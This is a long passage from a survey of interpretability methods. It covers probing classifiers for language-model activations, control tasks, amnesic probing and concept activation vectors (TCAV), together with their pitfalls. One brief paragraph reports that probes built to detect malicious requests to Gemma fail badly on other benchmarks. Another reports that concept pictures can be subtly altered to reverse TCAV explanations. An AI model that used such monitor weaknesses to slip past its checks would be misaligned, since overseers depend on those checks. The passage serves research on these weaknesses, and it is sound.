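Alain and Bengio pointed out that a probe could predict labels other than the network's own classes, and researchers in language processing used probes mainly in this way. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) compared two kinds of sentence embedding, which represents a whole sentence as a single vector. One was the average of the word2vec vectors of the sentence's words. The other was the final state of an LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory, that they trained to compress a sentence into a vector and rebuild the sentence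 from it. Their probes predicted which of eight length ranges the sentence fell into, whether it contained a given word, and which of two of its words came first.

Probes predicted the range of a sentence's length with 82% to 87% accuracy from most of the LSTM vectors and 45% to 65% from the averaged word vectors, while always guessing the most common range gave 20%. Adi and colleagues explain that averages keep some information about the number of words because the average of many roughly independent vectors tends to be shorter than the average of a few. For example, four perpendicular vectors of length one have an average of length 0.5, and 25 of them have an average of length 0.2. A linear classifier cannot compute a vector's length, but these probes had one hidden layer, so they could detect a property that need not lie along any direction.

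Early experiments on word order showed that a probe's accuracy can come mostly from information outside the sentence vector. An average of word vectors does not depend on the order of the words, yet probes on averages judged the order of two words correctly 70% of the time, against 50% by chance. Adi and colleagues then withheld the sentence vector and gave the probe only the vectors of the two words. Accuracy fell by only about 3 percentage points, so the probe had mostly learned which English words tend to come before others. Probes on 1,000-dimensional LSTM sentence vectors reached 91%, and withholding those vectors caused a significant drop.

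Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, extended the approach to ten tasks with 100,000 training sentences each. They took care to remove shortcuts. For example, when the task was to predict the main verb's tense, no verb form was the target in both the training and test sentences. The table gives the percentage accuracy on four of the tasks. The LSTMs read each sentence in both directions and keep the highest value of each coordinate. The trained LSTM had learned to translate from English to French.

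| Task | Most common answer | Average of word vectors | Untrained LSTM | Trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Number of the subject | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| Depth of the parse tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 |
| Whether one word is a substitute | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |

Tense is easy to predict because English sentences repeat it. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence, so an average of word vectors is enough. On the last task, deciding whether the researchers had replaced a noun or verb with another word, the untrained LSTM did much better than the averaged word vectors, and training added nothing. Without the untrained network for comparison, a probing score of 73% would look like evidence of what the network had learned. Training did help with the subject's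 number and the depth of the tree.

In another task, the probe had to identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contained. It scored 88.8% on the untrained LSTM and only 17.5% on one that had learned to reproduce its input sentence. The second network presumably still encodes the words, since it has to rebuild the sentence from the vector. Conneau and colleagues suggest that it encodes them in a complex form that their probe, itself a small neural network, could not easily read. Alain and Bengio had drawn the same distinction between information that is present and information that is easy to use.

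### Parse trees as squared distances

A parse tree links each word of a sentence to the word that it depends on. In "the dog chased cats", "dog" and "cats" depend on "chased", and "the" depends on "dog". The path from "the" to "cats" therefore has three links. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested whether a network's activations encode these path lengths. They trained a matrix B such that, for the activations h₁ and h₂ of any two words in a sentence,

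‖B(h₁ − h₂)‖² ≈ the number of links between the two words.

The network stays frozen, and all sentences share the same matrix. Suppose that B turns the activations of the four words into these vectors:

| Word | Vector after applying B | Squared length |
|---|---|---|
| chased | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| dog | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| cats | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| the | (1, 0, 1) | 2 |

Each link has its own direction, perpendicular to the others, so following a link changes one coordinate by 1. The difference between the vectors for "the" and "cats" is (1, −1, 1), and its squared length is 3, the number of links between them. The two numbers match because the squared lengths of perpendicular steps add up, and each step has length 1.

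Unsquared distances cannot represent every tree. If a verb has three dependents, each dependent must be at distance 1 from the verb and 2 from the other two dependents. The verb must then be the midpoint of every pair of dependents, which is impossible for three different points.

To recover a tree, Hewitt and Manning computed the squared distance between every pair of words and took the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. In the example, those links join the three pairs at squared distance 1, and they are correct. This tree doesn't show which word is the root, so a second probe predicts each word's depth from the squared length of its transformed activation, as in the last column. On the language models ELMo and BERT, the recovered trees matched the annotated parses far better than trees recovered from an untrained network.

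The structural probe's result is the learned map itself, which identifies a subspace where distances follow the parse tree. Most probing studies of the time reported only accuracy and ignored the weights. Often there was no single direction to report, because the probe had a hidden layer, as in the work of Adi and colleagues and of Conneau and colleagues. Probing therefore made it common to ask what a layer encodes, but it did not necessarily lead researchers to study directions.

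### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe is itself a trained model, so a high score may reflect what the probe learned from its labelled examples. Hewitt and Liang devised a way to measure this. They studied part-of-speech tagging, where the probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The activations came from the first layer of ELMo, which processes text with LSTMs.

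For comparison, they built a control task by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random tag. If "dog" is assigned the tag for conjunctions, the correct answer for "dog" is "conjunction" in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

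| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The first and third probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can also learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised enough random tags to reach 71.2% accuracy. Dropout, the most popular method for restraining probes, switches off random units during training. It made little difference, and the large probe had a selectivity of 4.1 with it. Making the probe much smaller worked better.

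The second row is also a finding about directions, although Hewitt and Liang present it as a finding about selectivity. A probe with a rank-10 weight matrix uses only ten projections of the activation, so ten directions are enough to tell 45 parts of speech apart almost as well as the whole activation does.

Selectivity can rank layers differently than accuracy does. The linear probe's accuracy was 97.2% on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second and 96.3% on an untrained LSTM, so by accuracy the second layer is worse than the first and hardly better than random weights. But the second layer had the highest selectivity, at 31.4, against 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer and the untrained network can easily identify the word itself, which is a strong clue to its part of speech, while a probe on the second layer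 has to rely more on what the network has computed from the context, because word identity is harder to read there. They conclude that a probe's results depend on its own capacity as well as on the representation it is given.

On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on, a bilinear probe was more selective but less accurate than a probe with one hidden layer. The bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words, scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. The probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% and 93.0%, so its selectivity was negative. Probes with hidden layers remained more accurate than the best bilinear probe in some of the settings that Hewitt and Liang chose for selectivity. They infer that a bilinear function may miss some of the information about syntax, in which case researchers who always used linear probes would miss it too.

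Low selectivity does not show that the activations lack the property. The control score depends on both how well the probe memorises and how clearly the activations identify each word, because a word's identity determines its random tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaces the separate classifier with a prompt to the language model. This method scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 percentage points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can account for success on random labels.

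Researchers also disagreed about whether a probe should be simple. As Belinkov recounts, Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that the most powerful probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain. Voita and Titov proposed instead to measure how hard that information is to extract, by counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that memorises needs more bits than one that finds a simple rule, even if both are equally accurate.

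### Changing a network's state with a probe

Controls of this kind test whether a property can be read from the activations, but the network may not use that property. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) describes an LSTM that learned to restore missing suffixes in Basque, where suffixes mark grammatical roles. Even when the network predicted the wrong suffix, its state largely contained the information needed to predict the right one.

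In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) went further and used probes to change a network's state. They studied how an LSTM language model makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the dog chases" and "the dogs chase". Agreement is harder when a noun of the opposite number comes between the subject and verb. They trained probes to predict from the LSTM's states whether the main verb should be singular or plural. Probes on the second layer's memory cell, which carries information from word to word, were right 91% of the time when the model preferred the correct verb form and 65% of the time when it didn't.

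They also trained a separate probe at each word position and tested it at all the others. Probes from the subject and the verb did poorly elsewhere, while probes from the words in between worked well on one another's positions. If the network always represented number along the same direction, a probe from one position would work at all of them. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that the LSTM represents number in at least two ways, one near the subject and another that lasts through the sentence. A single "number direction" fitted to the whole sentence would mix the two.

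In sentences that the model got wrong, the number was already poorly encoded at the subject, so this is where they intervened. They paused the LSTM after the subject and had the probes predict the verb's number. They then compared the prediction with the correct answer and moved the states a small step in the direction that reduced the error. For a linear probe that outputs a probability p, with the usual cross-entropy error, the new activation is

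a + 0.5 (y − p) w,

where w is the probe's weight vector, y is 1 or 0 for the correct label and 0.5 is the step size that they chose. If the correct answer is plural (y = 1) and the probe gives it a probability of 0.3, the activation moves by 0.35 w. The LSTM then reads the rest of the sentence from the changed state.

In one example, "An official estimate issued in 2003", the model had given "suggest" a slightly higher score (−5.698) than "suggests" (−5.753), where higher means more probable. After the step at "estimate", "suggests" scored −5.691 and "suggest" scored −6.436, while the scores of the words in between barely changed. The probes also predicted grammatical number more accurately at later words, so the effect persisted.

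Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on natural sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense variants, in which random words of the same grammatical type replaced the content words. The test has 41 natural sentences and nine variants of each, so the model got three more natural sentences and 18 more variants right. Each step used the correct answer, so the model could not have made this improvement by itself. But the experiment is evidence that the LSTM's choice of verb depends on the part of its state identified with the probes.

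### Removing what the probe finds

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a network uses a property by removing that property from its activations. If a network relies on part of speech to predict words, its predictions should get worse once no linear classifier can read part of speech from its activations. They applied iterative nullspace projection to the final layer of BERT, then had BERT predict each word from the projected activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

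The table gives results for six grammatical properties, in per cent. BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
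| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe can predict where phrases start and end far better than chance, yet removing this information slightly raised word-prediction accuracy. Removing part of speech harmed word prediction much more than removing random directions did. Elazar and colleagues conclude that a high probing score does not mean the network uses the property later. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property harmed word prediction, though six cases are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

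The experiment is hard to interpret for dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on. The projection removed 738 of the activation's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions hurt word prediction nearly as much. Elazar and colleagues count dependency labels among the properties that matter for word prediction, but this comparison only weakly supports that. The number of dimensions removed also depends on the method, since LEACE would need to remove at most 40 directions for the 41 labels.

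In a second check for unintended damage, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels back as extra inputs and retrained its final prediction step. Accuracy recovered to 97.3% with the 12 parts of speech but only to 73.8% with the dependency labels, so removing the dependency labels had also removed other information.

The results changed when BERT had to predict a hidden word from its context, as it does during training. Before any removal, its accuracy was about 57%. Removing the directions for the 12 parts of speech lowered it to 33.3%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 54.6%. The loss was concentrated in function words. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82.3% to 16.6%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In one sentence, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate". Removing the directions for the ends of phrases now lowered accuracy by only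 1.5 percentage points.

Elazar and colleagues then removed information about the 12 parts of speech from earlier layers. For hidden words, removing it around the third layer was among the most damaging, although probes could predict part of speech accurately only towards the last layers. So the layer where a probe works best is not necessarily the one where the property matters most. The test is limited because the projection removes only linearly readable information. When the words were not hidden from BERT, probes on later layers often recovered much of what the projection had removed.

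### What a probing score can support

Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that probes can identify features that a network uses, and Elazar and colleagues concluded that probes do not always do so. The two conclusions, which Belinkov contrasts, are compatible. Giulianelli and colleagues studied one grammatical property in one LSTM, and Elazar and colleagues found that removing part-of-speech information from BERT causes far more damage than chance would explain.

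Belinkov's broader objection is that the network and the probe are trained separately, so the probe's accuracy shows only a correlation between the network's activations and the property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the networks' activations. Belinkov doubts that probing can support absolute claims about the quality of a representation, but he thinks that with suitable controls it can support relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one layer than from another. Researchers have to intervene on the network to learn whether it uses the property.

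Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies Hewitt and Liang's method to part-of-speech data, because a probe could learn that "walk" is a verb without using any information about the word's role in the sentence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. That inference is too strong, because random labels show how much a probe can memorise but not whether it relies on something that merely accompanies the property in the training data.

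*False Sense of Security* (2025) documents such a failure in probes that detect malicious requests to language models. A probe on Google's Gemma-3-4b-it scored 98.8% on held-out examples from its training dataset, but 7.5% on HarmBench and 11.9% on AdvBench, two other collections of harmful requests. A probe trained on a different dataset scored 99.6% on held-out examples from that dataset, 29.5% on HarmBench and 34.2% on AdvBench.

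A control can also test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning recover the correct answer when researchers copy them into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which keeps the success rate at each position but breaks the link between labels and individual states. All 50 probes in the paper's main comparison beat this control. On average, their AUROC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was higher by 0.284 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and by 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

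## Concept activation vectors in image classifiers

Belinkov objected that a probe's accuracy shows only a correlation between a network's activations and a property. Kim and colleagues had proposed a partial answer for image classifiers in 2017. They trained a linear classifier on a layer's activations, as in probing, then measured whether moving the activations a small step perpendicular to the classifier's boundary changes the network's output. They called this perpendicular direction a concept activation vector (CAV) and the whole procedure testing with CAVs (TCAV).

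Kim and colleagues support their linear approach by citing Alain and Bengio's probes and work by Szegedy, Bau and their colleagues on directions in image networks. They cite Mikolov's word vectors as an earlier case of mapping a model's dimensions onto human concepts. They also say they were motivated in part by Nicholas Carlini's work on training linear classifiers for concepts outside a network's labels.

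### From pictures to a score

The analyst first collects pictures that show the concept, such as striped textures, and a set of random pictures. The analyst then runs both sets through the network and records the activations of one layer. Image networks usually have a grid of values for each feature map, so the analyst joins all the values into one long vector for each picture. A linear classifier then learns to separate the concept activations from the random ones. The CAV is the classifier's weight vector, scaled to length one and pointing towards the concept activations.

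The next step uses photographs of one class, such as zebras. For a photograph x, let f(x) be the activation of the chosen layer. Let h be the function that the rest of the network computes, from that activation to the class's score before softmax. If v is the CAV, the sensitivity of the class to the concept for this photograph is

S(x) = lim [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε as ε → 0, which equals ∇h(f(x)) · v.

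This is the directional derivative. The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs for which it is positive:

TCAV score = (number of class photographs with S(x) > 0) / (number of class photographs).

Suppose that the layer has two neurons, the CAV for stripes is (0.6, 0.8), and five zebra photographs have the following gradients.

| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | Directional derivative |
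|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.00 |
| 2 | (1, 0.5) | 1.00 |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | 1.00 |
| 4 | (0.5, −0.35) | 0.02 |
| 5 | (1, −2) | −1.00 |

Four of the five derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. A score near 1 means a small step towards the concept raises the class's output for almost every photograph, and a score near 0 means it does for almost none. A score of 0.5 means the concept has no consistent influence on the output.

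The score has to be interpreted differently for layers close to the output. If only a linear step separates the layer from the class's score, the gradient is the same for every photograph, so any vector that isn't exactly perpendicular to the gradient scores either 0 or 1, however small its effect.

### Random pictures and related concepts

A CAV from a meaningless set of pictures can therefore have an extreme score by chance. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues train the classifier many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random pictures each time. They keep the concept only if a two-sided t-test on the scores rejects a mean of 0.5, using a stricter threshold because they test two hypotheses.

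The test accounts for chance in the choice of random pictures but not in the choice of concept pictures, which stay the same. A concept can also pass the test even when its effect is small. If 500 scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, their mean has a standard error of about 0.0045, so a mean score of 0.52 would pass easily.

Related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have CAVs that are far from perpendicular. To tell such concepts apart, Kim and colleagues train the classifier on one concept against the other instead of against random pictures. This produces a relative CAV, and projecting an activation onto it indicates which of the two concepts the picture is closer to. With three textures, the negative examples for stripes are the dotted and meshed pictures together. With only two concepts, swapping the sets reverses the vector, so if brown hair scores 0.8 against black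 hair, black hair scores 0.2 against brown hair, unless some derivatives are exactly zero. A relative score depends on the concept chosen for comparison and does not measure a concept in isolation.

### Stripes, aprons and dumbbells

Kim and colleagues first checked whether CAVs matched their intended concepts. They made a CAV for "CEO" from photographs and sorted pictures of stripes by their cosine similarity to it. The three most similar pictures showed pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits CEOs wear. When they sorted pictures of neckties with a CAV for female models, the top three showed women in neckties. They also generated images that maximise a CAV's activation, and the images for knitted fabric, corgis and huskies resembled those subjects. These are selected examples that a person has to judge by eye, so they are weak evidence on their own.

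They then applied TCAV to the widely used networks GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Some results matched common sense, such as red being important for fire engines, huskies for dogsleds, and stripes for zebras. In one GoogLeNet layer, the "dotted" concept also had a high score for zebras, but the significance test rejected its CAVs. Among the concepts whose CAVs passed, "striped" was consistently the most important.

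The networks were also sensitive to concepts that nobody had intended them to use. The "female" concept was highly relevant to the class "apron", and the score for ping-pong balls was sensitive to race, confirming an earlier qualitative finding by other researchers. Race had more influence in layers closer to the output, while texture already influenced the zebra score in earlier layers. For dumbbells, "arms" mattered more than the other concepts tested, consistent with earlier computer-generated pictures of dumbbells that included an arm.

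The apron result means that moving the activation slightly towards "female" raises the apron score for most photographs of aprons. This reveals an association that the network's accuracy would not, but the result does not show whether the association is strong enough to change any photograph's classification.

### Captions as approximate ground truth

Nobody knows which concepts a network such as GoogLeNet relies on, so agreement with intuition can't show whether the scores are correct. Kim and colleagues therefore built a test case where they could estimate the answer. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption on each. In one version of the data, the caption always named the object. In the others, a random word replaced the correct caption with a set probability, which made the captions less useful. They trained four networks, each with a different amount of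 this noise.

To learn what each network relied on, they tested it on photographs without captions. A network that had learned to recognise the objects should still do well on these, unlike one that had learned to read the captions. They then made one CAV from each class's photographs and another from the captions, with the rest of each image's pixels shuffled.

For cabs, the networks relied more on the picture than on the caption at every noise level, and the picture's TCAV score was high. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the noise, and so did the picture's TCAV score. This agreement is good evidence for TCAV, though it comes from four networks and a few simple classes. The ground truth is also approximate, because accuracy without a caption shows whether the picture is sufficient, not how much the network uses the caption when both are present.

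The same networks were used to test saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output. Fifty people recruited online saw photographs with their saliency maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important one only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one of the two kinds of map indicated the correct answer, the other did not.

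The participants rated only saliency maps, so the study did not test whether people draw correct conclusions from TCAV scores. Later evidence on concept-based explanations is mixed. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, gave 125 people explanations that listed weighted concepts. Participants predicted the model's output correctly 64.8% of the time with eight concepts and 60.0% with example pictures, but individual results varied too widely for the difference to be convincing. When the number of concepts rose from 8 to 32, the share of concepts that people could recognise in a picture fell from 71.7% to 56.8%.

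### A classifier for eye disease

Kim and colleagues also tried TCAV on a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe), and doctors assign them by looking for signs such as tiny aneurysms or scars from laser treatment.

For grade 4, the signs that doctors use had high TCAV scores, and an irrelevant one had a low score. The network departed from medical practice on grade 1, where a type of aneurysm typical of grade 2 had a relatively high score. The network also often graded mild cases as grade 2, which suggests that it confused the signs of the two grades. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the network to give this type of aneurysm less weight for grade 1.

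TCAV alone can't make that correction, but the example shows its advantage over a probe. A probe could have shown that the aneurysms were readable from the activations, which is unsurprising in a network trained on retinas, but it could not have connected them with the grade 1 output. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) accordingly uses the classifier's accuracy to judge whether the network encodes a concept, and the derivative to judge whether the prediction depends on it.

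The directional derivative measures sensitivity to a concept accurately only if the direction represents that concept well. The vector perpendicular to a classifier's decision boundary may also reflect features that have little to do with the concept. In controlled experiments in *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) obtained vectors closer to the concept's true direction by subtracting the average activation for examples without the concept from the average for examples with it.

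### Why scores vary between runs

The TCAV score uses only the sign of each derivative, though Kim and colleagues acknowledge that there are other options. In the five-photograph example, the derivative of 0.02 counts as much as the one of 2.00. A small change in the CAV can therefore have a large effect on the score. If a different batch of random pictures gave the CAV (0.56, 0.83), less than 3 degrees from the original, the fourth derivative would become −0.01 and the TCAV score would fall from 0.8 to 0.6. The other four derivatives would change by no more than 0.1.

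Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied this problem in image, text, tabular and multimodal data. They proved that the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N as the number N of random examples grows, and found the same in experiments. The variance of the TCAV score, however, often fell at first and then levelled off. They attribute the levelling off to inputs whose derivative is almost zero, because the derivative's sign can flip no matter how precisely the CAV is estimated. Averaging the scores from s separate runs reduces the variance in proportion to 1/s. For a stable score, they therefore recommend dividing the random examples among several runs instead of using them all for one CAV.

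Schnoor and colleagues recommend the opposite, using all the examples for one CAV, because they replace the count of signs. They divide each derivative by its standard deviation (a measure of how much it would vary between CAVs trained on different samples) and pass the result through Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution:

score = average of Φ(S(x) / τ(x)),

where τ(x) is the standard deviation for photograph x. Clearly positive derivatives still count as about 1 and clearly negative ones as about 0, but a derivative near zero counts as about one half. If τ were 0.1 for every photograph in the example, the score would be 0.72 for the original CAV and 0.69 for the tilted one, instead of 0.8 and 0.6.

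Each term can be interpreted as the probability that the concept's true influence on that photograph is positive, assuming that the noise is normally distributed and that positive and negative influences were equally likely beforehand. Schnoor and colleagues also prove that, under their normal model, a less steep version has the same mean as the average of several runs and no larger variance. A single run should therefore be at least as stable as that average. Neither method can correct a CAV that is stable but points in the wrong direction.

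### Small steps and saturated outputs

A derivative describes only an infinitesimal step from the current activation. Suppose the zebra score rises with the amount of stripes until the reading along the CAV reaches 5, then stays level. For a photograph with a reading of 8, the derivative is zero, although removing the stripes would lower the score. Schnoor and colleagues note that the TCAV score treats a zero derivative the same as a negative one. A concept that the network relies on heavily could therefore score 0. To detect that reliance, an analyst would have to remove the concept from the activation and rerun the rest of the network, as Elazar and colleagues did for grammatical properties in BERT.

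### The pictures define the concept

The analyst's choice of pictures can matter more than the noise from random sampling. Ramaswamy and colleagues made CAVs for the same 32 concepts from two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal, in a network that recognises scenes. The table shows five concepts chosen at random. The AUROC values are percentages, so a CAV no better than chance would score 50.

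| Concept | Cosine between the two CAVs | AUROC, Pascal | AUROC, ADE20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag | 0.006 | 75.4 | 79.4 |
| Box | 0.086 | 80.1 | 83.0 |
| Ceiling | 0.267 | 93.0 | 96.6 |
| Pole | 0.059 | 79.3 | 89.0 |
| Rock | −0.024 | 82.8 | 92.6 |

The two CAVs for a concept had an average cosine of about 0.08 over all 32 concepts, so they were nearly perpendicular even though both recognised the concept well. In a high-dimensional space, many directions can separate the same two groups. The collections also differ in what appears alongside a concept. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using pictures similar to those the network was trained on. Kim and colleagues' significance test would not reveal the problem because it varies only the random pictures.

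They also question whether networks could be using the concepts in many explanations to recognise a class. In one experiment, the explanation of the class "bathroom" consisted of toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, but each of these was harder for a linear classifier to learn than "bathroom" itself. This makes it doubtful that the network recognises bathrooms by first detecting toilets.

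The example images used to define a concept can also contain a second concept. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) studied this with Elements, a set of artificial images that lets researchers control the colour, shape and texture of every object. When all combinations were equally common in the training images, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were not positively related. When red and triangle always occurred together, their CAVs were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept. CAVs for colours that exclude each other often had negative cosine similarity, so the CAV for "red" also represented "not blue" and "not green".

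In an intermediate version, only triangles could be red, but triangles could have other colours. "Red" then had a high TCAV score for the class of striped triangles, although colour is irrelevant to that class. The network classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, so Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that it used colour, and attribute the score to the overlap between the red and triangle CAVs. The perfect accuracy shows that the network could recognise striped triangles without red, but red could still have slightly increased its output for the class. Either way, the analyst can't tell from the score which of the two concepts produced it.

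Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, showed that someone can also reverse a TCAV result deliberately, by making subtle changes to the concept pictures without changing the network. Such changes can make stripes seem unimportant for zebras, or corgis seem important for honeycombs. Changes designed for one network also worked to some extent on others. Brown and Kvinge averaged the derivatives instead of counting their signs, so taking the derivatives' sizes into account does not prevent such attacks. They argue that where safety depends on an explanation, the explanation process needs protection as well as the network, and that the small set of concept pictures is its weak point.

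### Layers and positions

Kim and colleagues compute each CAV for a single layer, and CAVs from different layers can give contradictory results. Nicolson and colleagues call CAVs v₁ and v₂ from two layers consistent if adding v₁ to the earlier layer's activations has the same effect as adding v₂ to the later layer's. If f is the computation between the layers, this means that f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂ for every activation a. They prove that this is possible only if f is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats exactly with each step of v₁, a form it is unlikely to have in practice.

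A single ReLU shows why. Let v₁ be (0, 1). Adding v₁ to the activation (1, 1) changes the ReLU's output from (1, 1) to (1, 2), but adding it to (1, −2) leaves the output at (1, 0), so no single v₂ can match both changes.

On Elements, classifiers for shapes were over 93% accurate in every layer, but the scores for the "cross" concept suggested a positive influence on one class in one layer and a negative influence in the next. In a ResNet-50, scores from a late layer suggested that stripes raise the scores for tigers and leopards, while those from earlier layers suggested no sensitivity. Such conflicts were in the minority. Over many pairs of concepts and classes, Nicolson and colleagues counted how many layers' scores were above the average score of random CAVs and how many were below. The layers split evenly for 5.5% of the pairs on Elements and 2.1% on ImageNet, a large set of photographs.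 At least a quarter of the layers were on the opposite side of the average from the rest for 23% of the pairs on Elements and 14% on ImageNet.

They speculate that CAVs in different layers represent different components of a concept, and advise analysts to test several layers. *GCAV* (2025) instead proposes a single vector for all layers. In its tests on GoogLeNet, one layer gave every concept a high score for zebras, and its method made the scores much more stable across layers. But if the layers do represent different components of a concept, more uniform scores may hide those differences.

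A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears in the picture. Each location in a feature map has its own coordinates in the activation vector, so a classifier trained on pictures with stripes on the left may assign weight mainly to the left-hand locations. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise "striped triangles on the left" and made separate CAVs for stripes on each side. The left-hand CAV had a high score, while the right-hand CAV's score often did not differ significantly from those of random vectors. The network's sensitivity to stripes therefore depended on their position, which a single CAV for "striped" would not have shown.

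### Plausible scores for skin cancer

These problems can occur together without making the result look suspicious. Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma and made CAVs for signs that dermatologists use, such as irregular streaks, with 70 pictures for each sign. With random pictures as negative examples, the classifiers for the medical signs were only 50–65% accurate. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the negative examples were pictures that doctors had labelled as lacking the sign. Classifiers for irrelevant features, such as a ruler in the photograph, reached 80–90%.

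Many of the TCAV scores nevertheless agreed across layers, whichever negative pictures the researchers used, and irregular signs had high scores for the malignant class, as a doctor would expect. Someone who looked only at these scores could have taken them as evidence that the network reasons like a dermatologist. But with the labelled negatives, the CAV for regular blood vessels had a positive cosine (0.11) only with the CAV for the opposite concept, irregular blood vessels, probably because the two used the same negative pictures. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could produce meaningful scores.

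### Faster and automatic CAVs

Researchers still use CAVs, but they increasingly drop the classifier or the hand-picked pictures. *FastCAV* computes the vector from average activations instead of using the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. It tests this replacement in TCAV and in a method that finds concepts automatically, and the results were similar. Wenkmann and Garreau cite an average speed-up of about 46 times. This speed makes it practical to compute CAVs for many layers and stages of training, as *FastCAV* does for a ResNet-50.

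*ConEx* (2026) automatically finds concepts for each class and computes a CAV for each concept by subtracting average activations. It takes the negative examples from other concepts, as in a relative CAV. It then uses the CAVs to draw saliency maps for individual concepts, combining TCAV's use of concepts with the kind of picture that had misled Kim and colleagues' participants.

*Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) studies networks that judge how similar two images are, and obtains its concept vectors from sparse autoencoders. Instead of relying on a derivative, it changes one concept at a time in a network's activations and measures how the similarity changes. In its experiments, the changed activations stayed closer to the originals than the activations produced by editing the images.

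## Tests of single neurons against other directions

A concept activation vector usually combines many neurons. In the same years, other researchers explained image networks one neuron at a time, assuming that each neuron detects something a person could name. A few experiments tested this by comparing neurons with other directions in the same layer, and at first sight their results conflict.

### Pictures that excite a random direction

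To find out what a neuron detects, researchers often ran a set of pictures through the network and looked at the ones that gave the neuron its highest values. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wrote this as a search for the pictures x that maximise

φ(x) · e,

where φ(x) is the layer's activation and e has a 1 for the chosen neuron and a 0 for every other. The same search works with any vector, so they replaced e with a random one.

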